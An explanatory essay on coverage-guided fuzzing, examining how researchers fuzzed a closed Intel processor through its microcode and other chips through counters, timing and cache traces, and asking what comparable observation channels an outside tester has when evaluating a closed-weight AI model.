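# Fuzzing Closed Processors as a Model for Testing Closed AI Models

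## What fuzzing is, and why closed chips and closed AI models invite comparison

Fuzzing is a testing method in which a tool runs a system on large numbers of generated inputs and watches for faults. The name comes from Barton Miller, whose team at the University of Wisconsin fed streams of random characters to UNIX utilities and reported in 1990 that between a quarter and a third of them crashed. Large software companies now routinely fuzz their own products. Böhme, Cadar and Roychoudhury reported in *Fuzzing* (2020) that Google had found more than 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser this way over eight years, and another 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects over three years.

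Google found those bugs with coverage-guided fuzzing, in which the tool keeps the inputs that reached something new inside the program and alters them further. The method requires observing the system's internals, which buyers of commercial processors and most outside testers of commercial AI models cannot do. *Fuzzilicon* (Lenzen, Wu and colleagues, December 2025) describes a coverage-guided fuzzer for an Intel processor that works without the chip's design files, using feedback from its built-in microcode. Anyone who can reach an AI model only through an interface has a problem that looks similar, and may wonder how much of the solution carries over. No publication appears to make that comparison from end to end, and the relevant work is spread across separate literatures on software, processors and neural networks.

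### The fuzzing loop

The tester first supplies some starting inputs, called seeds. For a program that opens pictures, a few small image files will do, and a tester who has none can start with an empty file. The fuzzer picks a seed and alters it slightly by flipping a bit, changing a byte, deleting a block or splicing in part of another seed. It then runs the program on the altered input, while extra code at the program's branch points records which branches the program takes. This extra code is called instrumentation, and a compiler usually inserts it.

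After each run, the fuzzer separately checks for faults and for new coverage items. Checking for faults requires an oracle, the rule or reference by which a tester decides whether a result is faulty. The simplest oracle is whether the program crashed, and the fuzzer saves any input that crashes it. A coverage item is one thing the tests should reach, such as a branch in the program, and coverage is the share of these items reached so far. If the altered input reached an item that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds and will alter it in turn. Otherwise, the fuzzer discards it. The loop runs until the tester stops it or the time is up.

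Even for ordinary software, a fuzzer's designers must decide which inputs count as new. *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2017) explains that the fuzzer AFL counts each step from one block of code to the next and sorts the counts into ranges that double in size. AFL treats an input as new and worth keeping if it takes a step twice where earlier inputs took it once, but not if it takes a step 102 times where an earlier input took it 101 times.

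### A program with three conditions

The documentation of LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a fuzzing engine for software libraries, contains a toy program that shows why the feedback matters. The program checks whether the first byte of its input is "H", then whether the second is "I", then whether the third is "!", stopping at the first check that fails. It crashes if all three checks pass and otherwise does nothing visible.

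A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256 × 256 × 256, or about 16.8 million, three-byte inputs, and only one of them causes the crash. A tester who guesses at random will need about 16.8 million tries on average. A near miss such as "HI?" doesn't help, because the tester sees only that the program did not crash, just as with "zzz".

Branch coverage makes the near misses visible. A run might go as follows, with most of the discarded inputs left out.

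| Input | What the program does | What the fuzzer does |
|---|---|---|
| abc | fails the first condition | keeps it as the starting seed |
| aqc | fails the first condition | discards it |
| Hbc | passes the first condition, fails the second | keeps it |
| Hbx | passes the first condition, fails the second | discards it |
| HIc | passes two conditions, fails the third | keeps it |
| HI! | passes all three and crashes | reports it |

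Böhme and colleagues work out the arithmetic for a similar program with four conditions, and the same method works for three. Suppose each alteration picks one of the three positions at random and writes a random byte there. The chance of turning "abc" into something that begins with "H" is 1/3 × 1/256, or 1 in 768, so it takes 768 tries on average. Getting the "I" and then the "!" takes another 768 tries each, for a total of 2,304, compared with 16.8 million for blind guessing. For *n* conditions on *n* bytes, blind guessing takes 256ⁿ tries on average and guided guessing takes 256*n*². With four conditions, the figures are about 4.3 billion and 4,096.

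The guided figure is a best case, in which the fuzzer always works on its most advanced seed. If the fuzzer instead makes 65,536 alterations to each seed before moving on, the four-condition program takes about 262,000 tries, still about 16,000 times fewer than blind guessing.

Actual runs are messier, but they also show guided fuzzing getting further than blind fuzzing. *Greybox Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, gives two fuzzers 30,000 inputs each on a program that crashes on "bad!", starting from the word "good". The blind fuzzer, which goes back to "good" every time, never matches more than the first letter. The guided one saves "bo", then "baof", then "bad4u", and runs out of inputs one character short of the crash. In LLVM's sample run on the "HI!" program, the crash comes soon after the 1,832nd input. By default, however, LLVM's fuzzer also intercepts the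 comparisons the program makes and uses the compared values to guide its changes to the input, so the run doesn't test branch coverage alone.

The toy program is also easy to fuzz because it checks its three conditions one at a time. If it compared all three bytes in a single step, "HIc" would take the same branch as "abc", the fuzzer would have no reason to keep it, and the search would be close to blind again. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) similarly notes that random alteration is extremely unlikely to satisfy one narrow condition. An optional setting in LLVM's engine reduces the problem by treating a new degree of difference between two compared values as new coverage, but runs can be up to twice as slow and the collection of seeds may grow several times over. Guidance therefore works when the fuzzer can reach a fault in steps and the chosen coverage items register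 those steps.

### Black, grey and white boxes

Testers classify fuzzers by how much information the fuzzer uses about the program. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines a black-box fuzzer as one that observes only the program's inputs and outputs. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internals, typically by collecting the conditions along a path through the code, writing them as a formula and having a solver compute an input that satisfies them. On the "HI!" program, it would compute the three bytes without guessing. A grey-box fuzzer gathers partial information about each run, such as which branches the program took, without reasoning about what the code means. Coverage-guided fuzzing is the standard example.

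Using more information about a program's internals makes each test slower, and the extra information is not always worth the time. When Böhme and colleagues compared their grey-box fuzzer with the white-box tool KLEE on 50 programs, their fuzzer covered an average of 82% of the executable lines and KLEE covered 78%. KLEE found six of the nine errors in its own benchmark faster, but the fuzzer found five bugs that KLEE had not.

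Manès and colleagues concede that the boundaries between these categories are not always clear, since a black-box fuzzer may also collect some information about its runs. The labels also describe a tester's access more than the system under test, so the same processor can be a white box to its designers and a black box to its buyers. For a closed system, it is more useful to ask which observation channels the tester has. An observation channel is any signal from which a tester learns something about what happened inside the system.

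### What is closed in a closed chip

A processor's instruction set is the public specification of the operations a program can request and the results it can rely on. The microarchitecture is a particular chip's internal implementation of that specification, and it can differ greatly between chips with the same instruction set. On Intel's processors, simple instructions often translate directly into the chip's internal operations. For complex instructions, the chip runs microcode, small built-in programs that break each one into simpler operations. Most microcode is in permanent memory, but a small writable memory lets the manufacturer patch it after sale. Engineers design the microarchitecture in a register-transfer level (RTL) description, which is the chip's equivalent of source code.

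Anyone with the RTL can simulate the chip and instrument the simulation, much as a software tester instruments a program, and feed it short sequences of instructions as inputs. Outsiders with a finished Intel or AMD processor have had far less feedback to work with. Lenzen and colleagues list the values left in the visible registers, crash symptoms and built-in performance counters, but judge them all too coarse to guide a search deep into the microarchitecture. *SoK* (2026), a review of hardware fuzzing, finds that the field has yet to match the maturity and effectiveness of software fuzzing, and names finished commercial processors among the targets that return little feedback.

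### What is closed in a closed model

Current AI models are neural networks, made of layers of simple connected units often called neurons. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over a very large body of examples to reduce the model's mistakes. When the model runs, each unit takes in numbers from the units before it and produces a number called its activation. The activations change from one input to the next, but the weights stay the same. The weights are loosely comparable to a program's code, and the activations for one input to the record of one execution.

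Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Others keep the weights private and sell access through an interface, and their models are called closed-weight. Outsiders who test a closed-weight model may be testing a larger system built around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A tester may be unable to tell whether a filter blocked an answer or the model declined to give one.

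A model's internals can be unavailable to developers in two senses, and confusing them makes the comparison with chips go wrong. The internals are *withheld* when the firm that trained the model does not share them. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on another firm's model, for example, can send it text and get text back but cannot inspect its weights. The internals are *unreadable* when even the firm that trained the model, which has every weight and can record every activation, cannot tell from those numbers what the model will do. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) contrasts conventional software, whose control logic somebody wrote down, with neural networks, whose decision-making is implicit in a great many parameters.

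A processor is closed mainly because its manufacturer withholds the design description. Engineers put the branches and microcode routines there for reasons they could state, so an outsider who finds a way to watch the microcode is observing a designed structure. An outsider who obtained an AI model's weights could measure everything in the model, as its maker already can, but there is no agreed account of what those measurements mean.

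### Five premises

Researchers have nonetheless applied the fuzzing loop to neural networks. As late as 2020, Böhme, Cadar and Roychoudhury called the fuzzing of machine-learning systems under-explored. Guo and colleagues found 89 papers on coverage-guided testing of neural networks up to April 2025, the earliest from 2017. They excluded work that applies the method to anything other than neural networks, which suggests how separately these fields have grown.

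Coverage-guided fuzzing of the "HI!" program depends on five conditions, which are met so easily there that they can be overlooked. A closed model would be a comparable case only if it met the same conditions.

1. *The tester can observe a signal that depends on internal activity.* In software, instrumentation provides it. Without access to the internals, the tester has to find another observation channel.

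2. *There is a fixed list of items to reach.* LLVM's engine loads eight counters for the "HI!" program before it tries a single input, and the list does not change afterwards. Microcode has addresses, which can serve the same purpose. A neural network has no obvious equivalent, so researchers have proposed lists of their own, among them neuron coverage, a family of measures that count which units, or which ranges of their values, a test set has exercised.

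3. *Reaching new items helps to find faults.* In the toy program this is true by construction, because the crash sits behind the last branch. For neural networks Guo and colleagues describe it as an assumption underlying the method, and they list the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing among the field's open challenges.

4. *The tester can recognise a fault and reproduce it.* A crash is easy to recognise. Reproducing one is harder if the same input can lead to different behaviour, and LLVM advises testers to make the program as deterministic as possible. If a program draws random numbers that depend on the clock, two similar inputs may take different paths for no reason of their own, and the fuzzer fills its collection with inputs that only appear to be new.

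5. *Coverage carries information about what remains untested.* This one is unsettled even for ordinary software. Böhme, Cadar and Roychoudhury note that if black-box fuzzing amounts to random sampling, statistics offers ways to estimate the risk that a bug remains. A guided fuzzer chooses its next inputs in the light of earlier results, which biases the sample, and they list the correction for that bias as an open problem.

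A failure matters more in some places than in others. Without an internal signal, a tester can still find faults by generating inputs blindly, but only at roughly the rate that blind testing achieves on the "HI!" program. Without a dependable oracle, a longer search produces more outputs that nobody can classify. A tester who only wants to find faults doesn't need to know what coverage implies about the untested remainder, but a company deciding whether to deploy a model after a campaign that found nothing does.

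## How a closed Intel processor was fuzzed through its microcode

Lenzen and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt wanted to get an internal signal from a finished processor. They chose an Intel Celeron N3350, a low-power chip in a small Gigabyte desktop computer. They could access its microcode, and they used the microcode's addresses as coverage items. They presented the results in February 2026 at NDSS, an academic security conference.

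### A chip that earlier researchers had opened

A retail N3350 does not accept microcode written by its owner. Intel signs and encrypts its microcode updates, and the chip checks the signature before installing one. Intel's engineers have a debug mode called Red Unlock, which gives access to the chip's internal components and is supposed to require Intel's authentication key.

Mark Ermolov and colleagues got into that mode without the key by exploiting a vulnerability in the Management Engine, a separate controller built into the chip. They found two undocumented instructions that read and write the processor's internal memories in this mode. They also published the decrypted microcode and a disassembler, which turns its raw bits into readable operations. In *CustomProcessingUnit*, Borrello, Easdon and colleagues (2023) extended this work on the same model of processor by working out what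 individual micro-operations do and how the chip installs a patch. They released tools for writing and tracing microcode, one of which Fuzzilicon uses to compile its own microcode.

The N3350 in this experiment was therefore more accessible than an ordinary black box. In their conference slides, Lenzen and colleagues state that they exploited a vulnerability to unlock it. They could write to the chip's internals and read its microcode much as a programmer reads a disassembled program. Years of reverse engineering by others had supplied much of the information Intel withheld.

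Few other chips are open in this way. According to Borrello and colleagues, the only publicly known method relies on a vulnerability that Intel has since patched, is feasible only on Intel's system-on-chip designs, and has been made to work on only a few devices. Lenzen and colleagues expect Fuzzilicon to run on other unlocked Intel processors with small changes. A vulnerability disclosed in 2025 lets outsiders load microcode onto some AMD processors, but they left AMD for later because its microcode is still poorly understood. That may be changing. *The Angry Path to Zen* (2025), a talk published by the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, describes tools that alter instructions on AMD's Zen processors and expose some normally hidden internal state. The speakers used an electron microscope to read the permanent microcode of one chip.

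### Turning a patch into a counter

Intel's microcode patches work through hooks. Each hook pairs an address in the permanent microcode with an address in the small writable memory. When the chip is about to run the micro-operation at the first address, it jumps to the second and runs the code there. Intel uses hooks to bypass faulty code and run corrected code instead.

Lenzen and colleagues used them to count. In Fuzzilicon, a hook leads to a short routine that does the following.

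1. It saves the few registers it is about to use.
2. It adds one to a counter, kept in ordinary memory, for the hooked address.
3. It restores the registers.
4. It runs a copy of the micro-operation that the hook displaced.
5. It jumps to wherever the original code would have gone next.

After the test, the fuzzer reads the counters and learns which hooked addresses ran and how many times.

Copying the displaced operation lets Fuzzilicon count how many times an address runs. Its routine returns to a point after that operation, so the hook can stay on. The earlier tracer by Borrello and colleagues returned to the hooked address itself, which would have caused an endless loop if the hook had stayed active. Its hook therefore switched itself off the first time it fired, so the tracer could record that an address had run, and when, but not whether it ran again.

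As in AFL, counts let the fuzzer distinguish two inputs that run the same code a different number of times, so it can keep both. Suppose one instruction passes through a stretch of microcode once and another loops through it four times. A yes-or-no record would be the same for both, and the fuzzer would discard the second even though it exercised a loop.

Tracking microcode also makes it possible to distinguish between different paths through the same instruction. Intel's processors have an instruction that returns a random number. Its microcode first checks the processor's state and, depending on the result, may raise an error, hand control to other software or fetch the number. A fuzzer that tracked only which instructions had run would count this one as covered after its first use. Microcode coverage, the measure Lenzen and colleagues introduce, treats the addresses on each path as separate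 coverage items.

An input made only of simple instructions that bypass the microcode would register little or nothing on the counters, whatever it did elsewhere in the chip. So a count of microcode addresses can't support the claim by Lenzen and colleagues that their measure allows deep exploration of all the processor's microarchitectural behaviour.

### Sixteen hooks for 31,744 addresses

Fuzzilicon has 16 hooks to monitor the 31,744 addresses of the N3350's microcode. Lenzen and colleagues discovered that hooking an even-numbered address also diverts the odd address after it, to the next slot in the writable memory. Borrello and colleagues had believed that only even-numbered addresses could be hooked. Lenzen and colleagues placed a jump in the first slot so that their routine can distinguish which of the two addresses was reached, which allows 16 hooks to monitor 32 addresses.

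To check every address for a single input, the fuzzer would have to run that input again and again, moving the hooks each time:

31,744 ÷ 32 = 992 runs.

To reduce this number, the team first looked only at the addresses where an instruction's microcode begins. These entry points are at every eighth address in the first 4,096, so there are 512 of them. One hook can't cover two because they are too far apart, so checking them all with 16 hooks takes 32 runs.

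The fuzzer then follows only the routines that the input entered, using a map made in advance by analysing the disassembled microcode. The analysis divides the code into basic blocks, which are sequences of micro-operations that always run together in full. Each block therefore needs only one counter, and in an example on the team's slides, two counters replace five. When a block has run, the fuzzer moves its hooks to the blocks that could come next and runs the input again. It skips everything that follows a block that did not run.

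An input thus needs 32 runs, plus more for the conditional branches it meets in the microcode. The team reports a 31-fold saving, which is 992 divided by 32. The times reported for the two methods come from the same run counts. Lenzen and colleagues measured an overhead of 571 microseconds per run, which gives 566 milliseconds per input for 992 runs and 18 milliseconds for 32. Their slides describe the result as 31 times faster on average, but the paper's arithmetic supports that figure only as a best case, because it leaves out the extra runs for branches.

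The number of hooks does not affect this ratio. Borrello and colleagues put the limit for this type of chip at 64 hooks rather than 16. With 64, the full search would take 248 runs and the search of entry points would take 8, still a factor of 31.

Counting only the overhead, a 48-hour campaign could run about 305,000 inputs at 566 milliseconds each, or about 9.5 million at 18 milliseconds. Moving the hooks involves writing 144 separate values, so the team saved more time by creating a microcode routine that writes them all in one call.

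### Keeping the target running and the tests repeatable

The fuzzer assembles the coverage of one input from at least 32 runs, so the input has to behave the same way in all of them. Otherwise the fuzzer would combine parts of different executions as if they were one. This is hard to guarantee when random instructions run directly on a processor, because they can change its settings, overwrite data the next test depends on, or halt the machine. Microcode written from reverse-engineered knowledge can also freeze the chip.

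Lenzen and colleagues therefore divided the work among three small computers. The *controller* runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. It stores the collection of inputs, alters them and decides which to keep. The *agent* runs on the N3350 itself, without an operating system. It sets the hooks, runs each input and sends back the counters and the final contents of the registers. The *watchdog* runs on a second Raspberry Pi, which appears to the N3350 machine as a keyboard and a storage drive and can cut its power through wires soldered to the motherboard. If the agent stops responding, the controller has the watchdog restart the machine. The results are stored on the controller, so they survive the restart and a campaign can run unattended for days.

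On the N3350, each input runs in a virtual machine under a hypervisor, a layer of software that controls what the input can reach. Before every run, the hypervisor creates a new virtual processor with fixed starting values and clears the memory the input can write to. It intervenes when the input tries to use other hardware, executes an instruction whose result would vary from run to run, or exceeds its time limit. The instructions still execute on the real chip and use its microcode. This setup let the team feed the processor arbitrary bytes, whereas the three earlier fuzzers for finished processors that they reviewed all restricted their inputs.

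The agent also runs a second version of each input, with barriers that stop neighbouring instructions from overlapping. The fuzzer's oracle is a comparison of the two versions' final register contents, and the agent reports a possible fault if they differ.

### What the coverage trials measured

To test whether the feedback helped, Lenzen and colleagues ran the fuzzer with and without it. They ran each setup at least three times, for 48 hours each time. They used AFL's method of altering inputs throughout because it had outperformed a method of their own in every experiment. Some trials started from random bytes and others from valid instructions from three widely used software libraries.

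According to the documentation Lenzen and colleagues published with their code, the version without feedback is the same fuzzer with random values in place of the real feedback. This is a sensible control because it changes only the guidance. Starting from random bytes, the guided version reached a given level of coverage about eight times faster on average and finished with higher coverage. When the team pooled the runs of each set-up, the guided versions had also reached at least twice as many addresses that no other set-up reached.

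The eightfold figure does not show how Fuzzilicon compares with other processor fuzzers. Lenzen and colleagues considered a direct comparison impossible because earlier tools do not define coverage clearly, although one of their slides presents the figure as an advantage over the best existing coverage measures. A truly blind fuzzer would also be much faster, because it would not need counters and could run each input once instead of at least 32 times. Based on the team's timings, its overhead would be about a third of a millisecond per input, so it could try roughly 55 inputs in the time Fuzzilicon spends on one. According to *SoK*, which surveys 52 hardware fuzzers, guidance is worthwhile only when it saves more effort than the feedback takes to collect. The published trials do not settle whether it does so here, because the unguided runs presumably also had to collect coverage so that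 the team could plot it.

On average, a run that began with random bytes covered more than one that began with valid instructions, which the team attributes to repetition among the valid instructions. When the team combined the runs, those that began with valid instructions covered more. Guided runs from valid instructions reached 2,528 different addresses in total, the most of any set-up, because they overlapped less with one another.

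Together, the campaigns reached 2,867 addresses, which Lenzen and colleagues report as 16.27% of the 17,624 that can take a hook. This is 9% of all 31,744 addresses, and they do not explain why 14,120 of those cannot take a hook. Some may be filler, since Borrello and colleagues describe microcode as groups of three operations, with each group stored in four addresses and the last one left empty. Short programs in a virtual machine may also be unable to reach some of the hookable addresses, because parts of the microcode run only when the processor is in a special mode. If so, 16.27% understates how much of the reachable microcode the fuzzer covered. It is a first measurement, and the published figures include no other to compare it with.

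A more serious limitation is that the team used microcode coverage both to guide the fuzzer, which kept inputs that produced new coverage, and to score it. If the counters had returned mostly noise, following them would have brought no advantage, so the trials do show that a finished commercial processor can provide a signal good enough to steer a search, but not that the search became better at finding faults. For that, the team's slides rely on the assumption that more microcode coverage means reaching more of the processor's features. *SoK* cautions that a fuzzer can make measurable progress by its own standard without ever producing an input that exposes a failure.

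### Five findings

All five findings concern speculation. When a processor reaches a branch whose condition it has not yet computed, it guesses the outcome and starts on the instructions that follow. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results and takes the other path. The discarded work is not supposed to affect the program, but it leaves traces that attackers can sometimes use to read data they should not have access to, as in the Spectre and Meltdown attacks made public in 2018.

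Fuzzilicon's first finding was µSpectre, a class of flaws that another research team had already found by hand and named. Microcode contains its own branches, and the chip always makes the same guess for some of them. A wrong guess inside the microcode can affect the program's next instructions. During a campaign, the oracle flagged inputs whose results changed when barriers prevented speculation, and Lenzen and colleagues recognised the flaw as µSpectre.

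The speculation appears to have come from the counters used to take the measurements. Lenzen and colleagues explain that adding counters to microcode can trigger speculation that would not occur naturally, for example because the added code has branches that the chip guesses. This is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere in the paper that their method leaves the processor's behaviour unaffected, both in its visible results and in its internal workings. To limit the disturbance, the counting routine saves the registers it uses in a location that normally serves only one of the debug instructions, then restores them. But the routine still adds operations, which take time and may cause new guesses.

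µSpectre itself does not depend on Fuzzilicon, since the other team found it independently. What the rediscovery leaves open is whether the flagged inputs would misbehave on a chip without counters. The disturbance also affects coverage. The fuzzer moves its hooks between runs of the same input, so each run disturbs the processor in a slightly different place, and the hypervisor's fixed starting conditions cannot remove a difference that the hooks themselves introduce.

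For the other findings, Lenzen and colleagues used a different method. They wrote a microcode template with a branch that the processor always mispredicts, and inserted micro-operations where the chip would execute them speculatively and then discard the results. They compared the processor's state before and after to see whether any effects remained. The published code does this in a separate program from the coverage-guided fuzzer, with an option to go through all the instructions extracted from the chip's microcode.

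The results include two vulnerabilities that the team describes as previously unknown. In the first, speculative writes to the chip's internal control settings stayed in effect after the chip had discarded the work that produced them. One such write could switch off microcode patches, including security patches, and several dozen micro-operations could freeze the processor. In the second, the chip failed to undo speculative changes to its stored information about memory segments, which help determine what a program may access. Lenzen and colleagues write that this could let an attacker crash the machine or gain higher privileges if Intel's own microcode contains a sequence that makes such a change speculatively.

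The remaining two are observations about how the chip behaves. Under certain conditions, an instruction that needs microcode stops speculation, creating a timing difference that an attacker might measure. The paper presents this effect together with the results from the template, but demonstrates it in a separate test using ordinary instructions. Some discarded micro-operations also leave traces in the processor's performance counters. These traces are a possible source of leaks, although by the team's account they agree with Intel's documentation.

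Lenzen and colleagues reported all their findings to Intel before publication. Intel confirmed the attack scenarios but concluded that its existing protections were sufficient, and it assigned no CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for security flaws. This response is consistent with the technical results, because the team demonstrated the two new vulnerabilities by putting its own microcode into an unlocked chip, which an attacker could not normally do. The demonstration does not show whether the microcode that Intel ships contains a sequence an attacker could use. One of Intel's programmes paid for part of the work, and three Intel employees gave the team feedback.

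The evidence so far comes from one team and one model of chip. Lenzen and colleagues published their code, but the hardware is difficult to set up, so they asked the conference's reviewers to certify only that the code was available, not that it reproduced the results.

They also did not compare the number of faults found with and without feedback. The first finding came from a coverage-guided campaign, but the counters may have triggered it, and nothing indicates that an unguided campaign with the same counters would have missed it. The two new vulnerabilities came from a template that the team designed to expose faulty speculation. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) did find a link between greater coverage and the discovery of security violations, but it tested BOOM, an open-source processor core whose complete design was available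 for instrumentation. That study used a purpose-built coverage measure, which tracks how far the internal states of two copies of the processor diverge.

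## What an outside tester can observe in a chip and in an AI model

Measuring microcode coverage requires a processor that somebody has already unlocked. Testers of ordinary retail chips have to use weaker observation channels, and testers of closed-weight models are in much the same position. A channel's usefulness depends partly on its resolution, meaning whether different internal events produce different readings, and partly on how accurately those readings reflect internal activity. Noise can change a reading when the internal activity has stayed the same, and some internal activity does not affect the reading.

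### Counters, timing and cache traces

Commercial processors contain performance counters, which tally events such as mispredicted branches so that programmers can tune their software. Ormandy used these counters in 2023, while working at Google, to find a flaw in AMD processors. He writes in *Zenbleed* that there is "nothing really analogous to code coverage in CPUs", so he gave his fuzzer the counters' readings instead. The flaw let one program read data that other programs on the same core were handling, at about 30 kb per second. It appears only when a particular optimisation coincides with a wrong guess by the processor within a narrow window. Ormandy credits the counters with guiding the fuzzer towards that optimisation without any hint from him.

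Such counters helped to find a serious flaw in this case, although Lenzen and colleagues judged them too coarse to guide a deep search. It is unclear how much they helped, because Ormandy reports no run without them. A counter gives only the total for one kind of event, chosen by the manufacturer, so two inputs that each cause ten mispredictions look the same even if the causes are unrelated. Some totals are also unreliable. Pessel (2025), in *Fuzz Worthy*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, found that a counter of divider activity guided a fuzzer well on Intel processors, while a counter of prefetch instructions behaved inconsistently.

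Anyone who buys a chip can also measure how long its instructions take to run. *Osiris* (Weber, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2021) describes a fuzzer whose tests consist of three instructions. The first is meant to put some hidden part of the chip into a known state, the second may change that state, and the fuzzer times the third. It runs each test with and without the second instruction, and a large difference in time suggests that the second instruction changed something inside the chip. For example, the first instruction might remove an item from the cache, the processor's small, fast memory. If the second then reads that item, the chip brings it back into the cache, and the third can read it faster.

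A difference in timing shows that some hidden state changed, but not which one. On one Intel laptop processor, the fuzzer reported 68,597 combinations that made a difference, which the team grouped into 16 clusters. A single measurement can also be wrong. For one new effect, involving the instruction that returns random numbers, typical times differed by 228 clock cycles with and without the second instruction, yet a simple threshold identified the right case only 84% of the time. The fuzzer therefore repeats its measurements, and it reruns the tests in a different order because one test can leave the chip in a state that affects the next.

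Weber and colleagues knew of no feedback that could guide their search, so they tried combinations of instructions without it. One of their processors had 3,377 usable instructions, which makes 38.5 billion combinations of three, and a full pass took nearly five days. Allowing two instructions in each position would square the number of combinations.

Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues (2021), in *Revizor*, used the cache to get more detail than a single timing measurement provides. On the Intel processors they tested, the cache closest to the core has 64 sections. Their fuzzer fills the cache, runs a test program, and checks which sections the program disturbed. The result is a row of 64 ones and zeros, which includes the effects of memory accesses the chip made speculatively before discarding the work. This method can't detect activity that never touches the cache.

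The team repeated each measurement 50 times, threw out any row of digits that appeared only once, and combined the rest. They acknowledge that this could discard rare but real leaks. When two inputs produced different rows, the fuzzer swapped their places in the sequence and ran them again to check whether the difference came from the state earlier inputs had left the chip in.

Oleksenko and colleagues write that there is no way to measure coverage on a black-box processor. They did not treat these rows as coverage, and instead used a proxy that counts patterns in the test programs. These patterns, such as a write to an address followed immediately by a read from the same address, are likely to make the chip speculate. Once the tests have included every pattern, the fuzzer moves on to longer programs and combinations of patterns. It finds the patterns by running the programs in an emulator,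 so the count describes the programs given to the chip, and the team only expected it to correlate with new speculative behaviour.

*SoK*, the 2026 review of hardware fuzzing, compares the reported search times of three fuzzing tools. One of them, Medusa, alters known Meltdown-type attacks to find variants.

| Tool | What it looked for | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Revizor | a first example of each of four known kinds of leak | 5 to 73 minutes each |
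| Medusa | variants of known attacks | 26 hours, summed over three processors |
| Osiris | timing effects that nobody had described | about 21 days |

The review attributes Revizor's speed to its pattern coverage and the long runs of Osiris and Medusa to their lack of feedback. The times can't establish that, because the tools were looking for different faults. Revizor's times cover only the search for a first example of a leak already known to exist. The 21 days for Osiris cover a whole campaign that found four new effects, and Medusa's 26 hours produced 5,100 pieces of leaking code. Oleksenko and colleagues offer another reason for Revizor's short times, which is that leaks of this kind show up in many programs and a tester needs only one.

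### Testing a chip through a software stand-in

Google's data centres run on processors whose design files Google does not have. *SiliFuzz* (Serebryany, Lifantsev and colleagues, 2021) therefore fuzzed open-source software that imitates parts of a processor. XED decodes bytes into instructions, and Unicorn, an emulator, carries out instructions in software. Both can be instrumented, so LLVM's fuzzing engine could keep the byte sequences that reached new branches in them. The team turned these sequences into short, self-contained programs, each with a recorded correct result. They added some randomly generated ones, bringing the total to about 500,000, and ran them on the real machines, core by core.

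They were looking mainly for electrical defects, which arise in individual chips through faulty manufacture or wear, rather than design errors shared by every copy. About 45% of what they found had escaped every other tool available to them. In preliminary data on the faulty machines the system had identified, 40% failed only on tests collected from the stand-ins, 20% only on randomly generated tests, and 40% on both. The team had mixed the two collections early in the project, so it could not be certain which method had produced each test.

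The choice of Unicorn as the stand-in also seems to have influenced which defects Serebryany and colleagues found. Unicorn handles floating-point and vector instructions in ordinary C code, which gives the fuzzer good feedback, but it translates many other instructions on the fly, which gives poorer feedback. The most frequent findings tended to involve instructions handled in C. The researchers could not tell whether such defects are the most common or only the easiest to find by this method.

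An emulator of this kind follows the public instruction set but has no equivalent of most of the chip's microarchitecture, so its branch coverage is a poor measure of which parts of the chip a test has reached. The method can still work because the emulator is used only to choose the tests, all of which then run on the real chip. A poor emulator therefore leads to wasted tests rather than false findings.

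### What a model's interface returns

The interface to a closed-weight model returns far less information about the computation than a processor's counters do, although the details vary by provider and model. Text comes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A tool call is a request for other software to do something, such as search the web or run code.

| Signal | What it can distinguish | How it can mislead |
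|---|---|---|
| Answer text | the end result of the whole computation | random sampling changes it, and different internal routes can lead to the same words |
| Token counts | how much the model wrote, often including hidden reasoning | equal counts can hide different content |
| Log-probabilities, from some models | how close the leading alternatives were at each token | they fluctuate between identical requests |
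| Refusals | whether something stopped an answer | a filter outside the model may be responsible |
| Tool calls | which actions the model requested, and in what order | steps that need no outside software don't appear |
| Summaries of reasoning, from some models | the steps described in words | both the summary and the full reasoning may leave things out |

Of the things an outside tester can observe in an AI model, log-probabilities come closest to a measurement. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. A log-probability is the logarithm of one of these probabilities. Suppose a model completing "The capital of Australia is" gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.08. The log-probabilities are −0.11 and −2.53. The provider then alters the model, and the probabilities become 0.80 and 0.18, or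 −0.22 and −1.71 as log-probabilities. A tester who always asks for the most likely token gets "Canberra" both times and misses the change. The log-probabilities show that the wrong answer has become more likely, much as branch coverage shows a near miss in the "HI!" program.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) explain in *Surrogate Fidelity* that the difference between two log-probabilities, called the log-odds, is a weighted sum of the activations in the model's last layer. In the example, the log-odds fall from 2.42 to 1.49. They are therefore a true measurement of the model's internals, but they compress many activations, often thousands, into a single number. Many different internal states give the same log-odds, and the log-odds don't show how the model arrived at them.

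Many models don't even provide log-probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned log-probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens when asked. These included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and all the available xAI models. According to Chlenski and colleagues, the Claude and GPT-5 families give users none. Providers have a commercial reason to withhold log-probabilities, because researchers have used them to work out proprietary details of a model, including the size of its internal layers.

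A tester can estimate the missing probabilities by asking the same question many times. In 100 answers, a token with a probability of 0.08 would appear about 8 times, give or take 3.

In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) used such probabilities to predict whether a model's answer was right. After the model answered a question, they asked it roughly 50 follow-up questions, such as whether it thought its answer was correct, and recorded the probability of "yes" each time. They then trained a simple formula to make the prediction from these probabilities. On a set of school mathematics problems, the formula ranked a right answer from GPT-4o-mini above a wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 55% for the best competing method and 50% for chance. On some question-answering tasks, it did better than predictors that used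 a model's activations.

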